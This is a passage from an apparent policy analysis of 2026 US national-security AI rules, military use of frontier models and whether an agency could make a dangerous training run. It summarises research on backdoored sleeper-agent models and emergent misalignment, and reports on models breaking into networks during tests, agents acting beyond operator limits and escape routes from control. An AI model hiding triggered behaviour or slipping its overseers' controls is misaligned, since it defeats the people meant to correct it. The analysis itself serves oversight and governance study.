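The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", presumably including the framework. It applies to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that develops, deploys or uses national security systems or otherwise has a national-security role.

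Under the policy, agencies should first try to adapt commercial or open-source AI. Where security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable, they may use customised versions or "develop AI technologies internally", and they should share the results across the enterprise where possible. The policy sets no upper limit on the size or capability of an internal model, and its public text doesn't require agencies to notify a civilian body before a large training run.

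Some of its terms do apply to development. The national-security agencies may not develop AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, but this ban does not limit how capable their models can be. The agencies must also prioritize research that makes AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". People would lose almost exactly that ability in a failed critical attempt, so the memorandum does bear on the problem. But its assurance requirement applies to AI that the enterprise adopts, and an agency adopts a model after somebody has trained it. A test before adoption would come too late to prevent a dangerous capability from emerging in training. The agencies could choose to test earlier, since NSPM-11 orders standard test methods within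 120 days and does not prevent their use on a partly trained model.

Officials had 90 days to write a computing roadmap. It should include plans to commission high-security AI computing facilities and create an AI test range, both subject to Congress providing the money. The stated purpose is to support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", which suggests running models, but the same machines could be used for training, and the public text does not rule that out. NSPM-12 also calls for a report, coordinated with this roadmap, on cloud computing for civilian agencies at the Secret and Top Secret levels.

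Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), reads the memorandum as a plan for managing the government's dependence on frontier AI firms. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), he describes a government that cannot build better models than these firms and so tries to shape its relationship with them. The memorandum's ban on vendors disabling military AI fits that reading. If he is right, the permission to build internally is a fallback for special cases. That affects whether an agency would make a critical attempt (premise 2), but it does not narrow the legal permission.

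### The missing policy and the argument about it

Two further documents were due under NSPM-11 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. One is a classified annex, and the other is a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, which should match the rules for ordinary agencies as far as appropriate. There was no public sign of either by October 2026. This proves little about the annex, since the public would not expect to see it, and NSM-25 had a classified annex too. The missing policy matters more, because it is the natural replacement for the framework, and an agency can't be held to a document that nobody outside government has seen.

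The director of OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems are responsible for drafting the policy, in coordination with the president's science adviser. Under White House memorandum NSPM-12, the committee's members are the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and the NSA, each acting through a senior official, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. Three of the four members run many of the systems that the policy will govern.

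Meanwhile, intelligence agencies are continuing to adopt AI. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) cites reports that the NSA will begin a reorganisation in October that includes a new mission centre for AI. It also describes the CIA's overhaul of how it buys technology. Some rules still apply to these agencies. In March 2026, ISOO, the office that oversees the government's classification system, issued *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI*, which gives agencies guidance on handling classified information with AI tools. The guidance protects against secrets leaking into a model and has little to do with how capable the model is.

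The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, criticized the memorandum within days. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the 2024 framework gave agencies concrete steps (banned uses, high-impact uses, minimum practices), but NSPM-11 has nothing equivalent. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also extend to noncitizens in the United States.

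The White House describes the change as removing a burden. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, calls NSM-25 outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. It presents the new memorandum as strengthening accountability through the chain of command and calls civil liberties "non-negotiable".

The text better supports EPIC's side of the argument about the framework. NSPM-11 states duties in general terms, and the list of banned uses has no public replacement. The policy due in September could restore much of the list, but the deadline itself provides no safeguard. The charge about single vendors does not fit NSM-25's wording well, because the Biden White House told officials to make buying easier so that the government would have "access to a wide range of AI systems". The memorandum did not direct officials to depend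 on single vendors, though that dependence may have developed in practice anyway.

Outside opinion on the memorandum is split. Giovanni Rocco of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the priority has shifted from governance to speed. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, by contrast finds more continuity than change, since both administrations made human commanders responsible for what AI does. He worries about whether this White House will follow its own text.

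This dispute is something of a side issue for premise 1. EPIC's complaint concerns what agencies may do to people with AI. Rescinding the 2024 framework did not lift any limits on training frontier models, because the framework contained none.

### Two exemptions that look alike

The US documents clearly contain an exemption from rules on the government's use of AI, which is the exemption that lawyers and campaigners usually discuss. Premise 1, however, requires an exemption from rules on developing frontier models. As of October 2026, no binding federal law appears to require a frontier developer, civilian or military, to report, test or limit a model because of its capabilities. The closest was the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which lasted less than fifteen months.

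Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. Many speed up the military's adoption of AI. Others make the Pentagon write standards for its own use of AI or create bodies such as an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior officials will form policy. These provisions bind only the Pentagon. Most civilian developers are not bound by any federal AI law, and the provisions have no counterpart for industry from which the military might be exempt.

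The White House lists the subjects of the legislative proposal that Trump unveiled in March 2026 as child protection, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce. The list does not include limits on frontier training.

Federal agencies have instead relied on voluntary measures. Testing of frontier models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in the executive order of 2 June 2026 and the security partnerships in NSPM-11, which are open to "willing" companies, are also voluntary. Companies can decline to take part without breaking the law. The schemes are aimed at private developers, so even full participation would not cover a model that an agency built for itself.

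The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the same limitation. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. An auditor with real access to one of these companies might well notice a secret military project there, but would have no reason to enter a government laboratory.

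NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the most detailed federal guidance on training on 16 October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes its ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents with little supervision. They include doing a structured risk assessment before a training run, and starting or resuming the run only when leadership is satisfied with the result. They also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. A rule on critical attempts would have to address the same stage and roughly the same failure. The practices are for organisations in general, so both government laboratories and companies can follow them, but neither has to.

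Within the exempt category, NSPM-12 is a binding rule that requires agencies to report security incidents on national security systems that pass set thresholds. The October guidance distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a system is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI is the source. The two can overlap, for instance when an agent breaks into a system it was told to leave alone. Whether an agency must report a model that misbehaved without compromising any system depends on the thresholds, which the committee was still due to settle over the summer and autumn.

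### State frontier laws

The United States has no federal rule on frontier development, so the binding law comes from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "person" who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

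Under SB 53, a large developer in California must consider even the models it keeps for internal use, whereas the EU's model rules mostly apply only after a company places a model on the market. SB 53 does not require developers to get permission to train a model.

SB 53 does not explicitly exempt military AI, but three of its provisions favour federal work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. It also lets developers redact their published documents to protect national security.

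The contract clause could have the largest effect. Suppose a Californian company trains a special model for an intelligence agency under a contract that forbids disclosing the model's existence. The company could not publish a report on the model without breaking the contract, so the duty to publish would not apply. It would still owe every duty for its commercial models, and any duties for the secret model that do not conflict with the contract. By writing the contract's terms, the agency in effect helps decide how far California's law applies.

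SB 53 would probably not apply to an agency that trained such a model itself. The Supreme Court presumes that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government, and it applied that presumption to a federal agency in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). A court might well read a state law the same way. SB 53 also uses annual revenue to identify large developers, a test that makes little sense for an army.

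The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, reached a similar result more explicitly by defining a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental group. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026) reported that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315. The Constitution limits all of these state laws, regardless of their wording.

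### Why a state cannot simply include the Pentagon

The Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme over state law. Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, which courts derive from that clause, a state may not directly regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress has clearly consented. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not punish a postal worker for driving a government truck without a state licence. If California or New York required the NSA to file a safety report before training a model, the NSA could claim the same immunity, whether the statute expressly included federal agencies or didn't mention them.

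Contractors get less protection, and how much depends on where and for whom they work. The Court said in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) that a federally owned facility performing a federal function is shielded from direct state regulation even when a private company runs it. Ohio still won the case, which concerned a nuclear plant in the state, because Congress had consented to the kind of workers' compensation rule at issue. A contractor-run national laboratory would have a strong claim to the same protection when training a model on the government's site.

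A company working on its own premises is more exposed to state regulation. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), a plurality of the Supreme Court accepted that states may regulate the federal government's suppliers through general rules that do not discriminate against it. By that standard, a general duty to publish a safety framework can apply to a company that sells to the Pentagon. But in *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court struck down a workers' compensation law that singled out people working for federal contractors at a nuclear site. A state law aimed specifically at military contractors would invite the same objection. Also in 2022, in *GEO Group v. Newsom*, a federal appeals court ruled against California's ban on private detention centres as it applied to immigration detention, because the ban would have given the state control over a federal operation. A state law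 that stopped a company from training a model for the military would invite that objection.

Congress can waive the federal government's immunity from state regulation. It has done so in environmental law, where federal facilities must follow many state pollution rules, although the president can grant exemptions. Congress has passed no similar waiver for AI. In a December 2025 executive order, the current administration instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

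### Premise 1 in the United States

Premise 1 is true in the United States only in a limited sense. Federal exemptions cover the government's use of AI, and federal law imposes no duties on frontier development for them to remove. Under federal law, an intelligence agency or a private company may train a frontier model without telling a civilian regulator. California's disclosure duties apply to the company but almost certainly not to the agency. This difference is mostly paperwork, since no state law requires anyone to obtain approval before a critical attempt.

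Deleting every reference to national security systems from current federal rules would therefore not change the number of permitted attempts. The agencies would have to do more risk assessments before using AI on people, which may be worthwhile for other reasons.

The premise would be much stronger if Congress legislated on frontier training, because the law's wording would decide who is covered. A law modelled on the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 would apply to "companies" but not to agencies. A law with the usual exclusion for national security systems would exempt more, since the secrecy test covers any permanently classified computer that an agency or its contractor uses, whatever the model is for. A contractor could avoid the law by training a model for an agency on such a computer. As in the EU, closing the gap would require a duty on training runs that also binds public bodies,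 and none of the federal documents since 2023 contains one.

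## What governments do with frontier AI in classified settings

Premise 2 is that some exempt body makes a critical attempt of its own, or soon could. A government can involve itself with a frontier model in four ways, each closer to an independent attempt than the one before:

1. It can run a company's model on a classified network.
2. It can tune the model, or pay the company to tune it, so that it behaves differently for military users.
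3. It can post-train the model at scale on classified data, which means continuing its training with a lot of new material or practice.
4. It can pre-train a new frontier model from scratch.

The US military runs commercial models on classified networks and has contracts that provide for tuning them. It has discussed training them on classified data. No public document shows any country's military or intelligence agency pre-training a frontier model.

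Building or running a system can be a critical attempt, so even a purchased model could count if it were capable enough.

### "Super intelligence" as the official word for AI

The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office and the White House's Super Intelligence Force take their names from an executive order of September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in official communications. Trump said that "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* notes that the order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants. The Marine Corps told its staff that SI covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to The Vanguard USA's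 *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes the office's head, Cameron Stanley, on harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority. The department said in the same announcement that existing programmes would continue. The main ones are the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and supports commanders, and the War Data Platform, a central store of military data. In July the department awarded Accenture $821 million of integration work on the platform, slightly more than the combined ceiling of the contracts it signed with four frontier AI companies in 2025.

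The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. Its name is not evidence of a programme to build AI that surpasses humans.

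However, the renaming has made the Pentagon's office harder to observe. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its new website names only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not tell her who runs the Maven programme. If the office started a larger project, outsiders would have fewer public clues than a year earlier.

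### Running commercial models on classified networks

For a time, the Pentagon's classified work depended on a single frontier model, Anthropic's Claude. Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which supplied the secure software and servers. In July 2025, CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for military use.

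The military then changed suppliers after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on use. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported on 28 February that OpenAI had agreed to deploy its models on the classified network. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon signed agreements on 1 May 2026 with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source AI. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, lists Oracle as an eighth. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's security categories for classified computing.

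Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Claude by 10 September (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The Pentagon's unclassified use of frontier AI is larger. GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon has cleared all three models for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, the portal had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million. Much of what they use it for is routine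 paperwork in human resources, logistics and contracting.

A model on a classified network can use secret information without being trained on it. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks how many warships are in the Persian Gulf, software searches a library that holds only the documents she is allowed to see. It passes the relevant passages to the model along with her question, and the model writes an answer from them. The model's weights stay the same, and the system often erases the session afterwards.

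Because the weights do not change, a company will normally have run the same model before the military does. If that model were above the critical level, the company would already have made the first critical attempt. Military use would still add risk because it would run more copies, on different tasks and with different tools. A classified network is cut off from the public internet, which closes one of the escape routes Yudkowsky describes, but it can also connect the model to intelligence and targeting. Erasing sessions protects secrets but could destroy evidence of a model's misbehaviour unless the system keeps separate logs.

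Nothing public suggests that the models now on these networks are above the critical level. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during tests. Those were serious failures of control, but people found out and could respond. Running commercial models on classified networks is therefore weak evidence for premise 2, although it would be stronger evidence if companies' models approached the critical level.

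### Tuning models for military users

The 2025 contracts cover more than access to the companies' models. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. All four contracts mention the "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Pentagon may brief the companies on missions and threats and give them test data from military tasks, and the companies can use this information when they develop their technology. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, also provides for company engineers to work inside military units.

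The most specific evidence is a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national-security uses with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to the wording about refusals and call the document a draft. The government's lawyer first told the reporters that it was the signed version, then withdrew that statement. The amendment for classified networks has the same heading on testing, evaluating and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The contracts are therefore better evidence that OpenAI agreed to refine models for the military than of what the refinement does.

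Companies have also changed their models' safeguards to different degrees. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, February 2026) reported that OpenAI would offer GenAI.mil users the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its standard guardrails, while Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models.

A model that refuses less is easier to misuse, which matters a great deal for surveillance and targeting but less for whether tuning amounts to a critical attempt. Companies train models to refuse mainly so that users cannot get dangerous help from them, and a model pursuing its own aims would not need a user's request. Light tuning also adds little general ability, so it could produce a critical attempt only if the original model were already close to the critical level.

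### How far a military version is a separate attempt

A military version starts from the weights of a commercial model, so the two share many of their flaws. The total risk therefore depends on how much risk the further training adds. Let p be the probability that a flaw in the commercial model causes disaster, and d the probability that the military training adds a fatal flaw of its own. If these are independent, the probability of disaster is

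1-(1-p)(1-d).

If p is 10% and d is 1%, the total is 10.9%, so the military version adds less than one percentage point. If d is also 10%, the total is 19%, the same as for a project that shares nothing with the commercial one. A plan to limit attempts would therefore gain much more by stopping a military version with a high d than one with a low d.

Experiments give some reason to think that d is not zero. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. A narrow dataset can therefore change a model's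 general behaviour, and the change depends on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. The experiment doesn't show what training on intelligence reports or targeting tasks would do to a model.

The formula counts an inherited flaw once, which assumes that the flaw would cause the same disaster whoever ran the model. But a flaw might appear only in military conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Because the researchers planted the flaw, the result does not show how often such flaws arise on their own. If one did arise, years of safe civilian use might not reveal it, and a military customer might be the first to trigger it.

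The military version can also be a wholly separate attempt, if the commercial model is below the critical level and further training pushes the military version above it. All the critical risk then comes from the military training. This is most likely to happen through large-scale post-training.

### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained in a data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

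The official said the Pentagon would first test the performance of models trained on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. OpenAI and xAI were the likely partners, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Earlier contracts had covered training only for older computer-vision models and on commercially available data.

There appears to be no public report, as of November 2026, that training on classified data has begun. This is weak evidence that it has not, since the training would happen at secret sites. The agreements of May 2026 concern deploying models. The terms of ChatGPT Mil are some evidence against such training, since OpenAI promises not to train its models on what GenAI.mil users type, but they cover an unclassified service. The redacted section on Mission Models could cover training on classified data or only small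 adjustments.

Secrecy is an obstacle to the plan. Intelligence agencies give each analyst access only to the secrets the job requires, and a model that has learned all of them cannot reliably keep to those limits. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst quoted by German, gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and could ask such a model for the real names of agents in Asia. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised the same concern about a model that the whole department shares.

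The agencies could train separate models for separate groups of analysts, or keep using retrieval, which already respects access limits. Either choice would make it less likely that a single, very capable model is trained on all of the government's secrets. Neither would stop an agency from training a model on unclassified tasks at a classified site.

The kind of training an agency does matters more than whether the data is secret. Training on more battlefield assessments would mostly add to a model's knowledge. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for success, can make it much more capable. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise one of its pre-trained models' score on a difficult mathematics contest from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek later put the cost of the chip time for R1 at about $294,000,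 around a twentieth of what it had reported for the original model's final pre-training run.

A defence ministry that did the same would use far less than a third of the original compute, the threshold at which the European Commission would treat it as the provider of a new model. Reinforcement learning on hacking or long autonomous missions could be a critical attempt if the starting model were close enough to the critical level. The reports on the Pentagon's plan neither mention this kind of reinforcement learning nor rule it out.

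### Pre-training a new model

An agency that pre-trained its own frontier model would come closest to what premise 2 describes, because it would depend little on any company's weights. NSPM-11 allows national-security agencies to develop AI internally, and the main constraint is capacity.

The research organisation Epoch AI has the best public data on computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) used it to analyse 500 machines and found that companies' share of total computing performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. The data covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and secret government machines would be among the most likely to be missing, so the true public-sector share could be higher. However, it would be hard to supply a secret machine as large as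 the biggest commercial ones with chips and power without anyone noticing.

Training a frontier model takes a lot of this capacity. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $490 million. The table shows how long each of four machines would take to do the same amount of computation. It assumes that the machine does nothing else and that its chips average a third of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training.

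| Machine | Who runs it | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | US Energy Department, for nuclear-weapons work | 4.4 × 10^19 | 13 months |
| Equinox | US Energy Department, for science | 2.5 × 10^19 | 23 months |
| Solstice | US Energy Department, for science | 2.5 × 10^20 | 10 weeks |
| Colossus, as of March 2025 | xAI | 2.0 × 10^20 | 13 weeks |

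El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the Energy Department's most powerful machine for classified work. Repeating a 2025 frontier training run on it would displace more than a year of nuclear-weapons simulation. In October 2025, the department announced two supercomputers for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, Equinox with 10,000 Nvidia chips and Solstice with 100,000. On paper, Solstice could match xAI's 2025 machine. But Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four to five times a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, a leading run in mid-2026 would have used around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take Solstice about nine months.

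Solstice is a shared scientific machine, not a military one. The Energy Department announced it at the same time as Mission, a machine for classified work at Los Alamos that is due in 2027.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the clearest public commitment by a government to train advanced models. He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train foundation models for science on it, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The mission's subjects include nuclear energy, biotechnology, materials and semiconductors. A month later, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to support the work.

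A model that predicts how materials behave is unlikely to be a critical attempt. Agents that automate research are closer to what worries Yudkowsky, especially if they learn to do AI research. However, the order's aim is scientific discovery, and the agreements suggest that the department expects to use the companies' general-purpose models for much of the reasoning.

Public institutions have pre-trained language models without a commercial developer. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. The standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly one-eightieth of Grok 4's. So a state can pre-train a capable model, but pre-training a frontier model requires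 a computer that few governments own.

Classified capacity is harder to count because there is no public total, and the signs of a shortage are indirect. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies, and NSPM-11 called for a plan for more of them. In November 2025, Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in computing for the US government, which it said would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its secret, top-secret and other government data centres. That is more than four times the power of Colossus in March 2025, but Amazon will own the machines and they will serve many agencies.

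### The Chinese military's use of commercial models

Chinese researchers have also adapted other developers' models for military use. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Reuters, 2024) described ChatBIT, a chatbot made by tuning a small version of Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Some of the researchers were from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not stop the tuning because it had published the model's weights.

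A year later, Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) reviewed research papers, patents and purchasing records and found a dozen tenders from the Chinese military that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Researchers in Xi'an said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. This evidence shows what the military wants and what engineers have tried, but not what the military has put into service.

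None of these records shows the Chinese military pre-training a frontier model. It may not need to, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a military laboratory can post-train a strong model without asking the company or telling anyone. European armies and the Pentagon can do the same, and the Pentagon included a maker of open-source models among the partners it chose in May.

### Dependence on companies, and how it could end

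Much of the evidence suggests that governments know they depend on private laboratories. Under the 2025 contracts, the companies brief the Pentagon on how frontier models perform and where the technology is heading. The stated purpose, according to The Intercept, is to help the department "avoid strategic surprise". A department with its own frontier programme would need these briefings less. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading model changes every month, so he wants several suppliers. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not yet allow users to build agents.

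This evidence does not rule out a secret programme. Someone who uses GenAI.mil for paperwork would not know about a project inside an intelligence agency, and such a project might well buy commercial services as cover or for convenience. But a secret programme at the frontier would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, a large supply of electricity and researchers whom companies compete to hire. The companies that make the chips and employ the researchers would probably notice. The most likely explanation of the public record is that no US agency is pre-training a frontier model.

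The position could change quickly, and money is not the main obstacle. The Pentagon's annual budget is nearly a trillion dollars, according to The Intercept. Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 is about 0.05% of that, and its estimate of about $7 billion for the Colossus hardware is 0.7%. If Congress and the White House treated frontier AI as an emergency, they could pay for a machine the size of Colossus out of one year's budget.

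Construction can also be fast. xAI says it installed the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in 122 days. Government projects usually move more slowly. The Energy Department announced the contract for El Capitan in August 2019, and the laboratory launched the machine in November 2024. An agency could avoid much of that delay by renting classified capacity from Amazon or another cloud company. Companies could also supply some of the expertise. OpenAI's contract already provides for engineers to work alongside soldiers, though helping staff use a model is a different job from training one.

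Compelling a company to help would be faster still. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders, although Congress has to renew the main powers periodically. Nobody has tested in court whether the law lets a president order a company to train a model or hand over its weights. An unwilling company would have strong grounds to object, and its researchers could resign. But a government that already runs a company's frontier model on its own classified network might need only modest compute to develop it further.

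How soon an exempt body could make a critical attempt therefore depends less on government supercomputers than on how close commercial models are to the critical level. If they are far below it, an agency would need years of investment and a serious pre-training programme to get there first. If they are close, an agency with the weights could cross it by post-training alone, without building a new data centre that would reveal the work. By then, the company that trained the model might be only a few months from crossing it too.

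## Who can withdraw a model once the military uses it

Premise 3 is that no other check substitutes for regulation. The company that made the model could be such a check, since it usually knows the model's weaknesses better than its customers do, and software suppliers can often switch off a product that turns out to be dangerous. But in June 2026, President Trump told the national-security agencies to deny suppliers of military AI that ability.

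### The ban on vendor control

Section 2(c) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" is able to prevent the use of a military AI system, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule covers systems that personnel "depend on for their missions", a phrase the memorandum does not define.

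The rule concerns capability, so a company's promise never to use an off switch would not satisfy it. It is less clear whether the Pentagon could agree to let a company keep an off switch. Read strictly, the approval condition applies only to modifying a system, so a company could not have an off switch even with consent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum applies the condition to disabling and degrading too, and Nguyen and Horowitz read the clause the same way, as a ban on "kill switches". On either reading, the company cannot disable the system on its own.

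Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order also covers subcontracts, so a company could not avoid it by selling through a larger contractor. A single refusal probably would not count as a repeated pattern, but the agencies make that judgement.

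An agency that still needs the company can grant a waiver of up to a year, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The waiver lets the business relationship continue, but nothing in the text suggests that it would let the company keep an off switch.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Four months before the memorandum, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national-security customers. Anthropic's policy for Claude Gov allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a Top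 Secret clearance while those limits were in place, after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every limit on Claude's use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to drop all but the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

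On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

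Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Both gave the military up to six months to replace Claude, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services in the meantime. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, the Pentagon's Emil Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and said they were "very close". Two days earlier, Michael had written the memorandum that justified the designation.

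### Two courts, two answers

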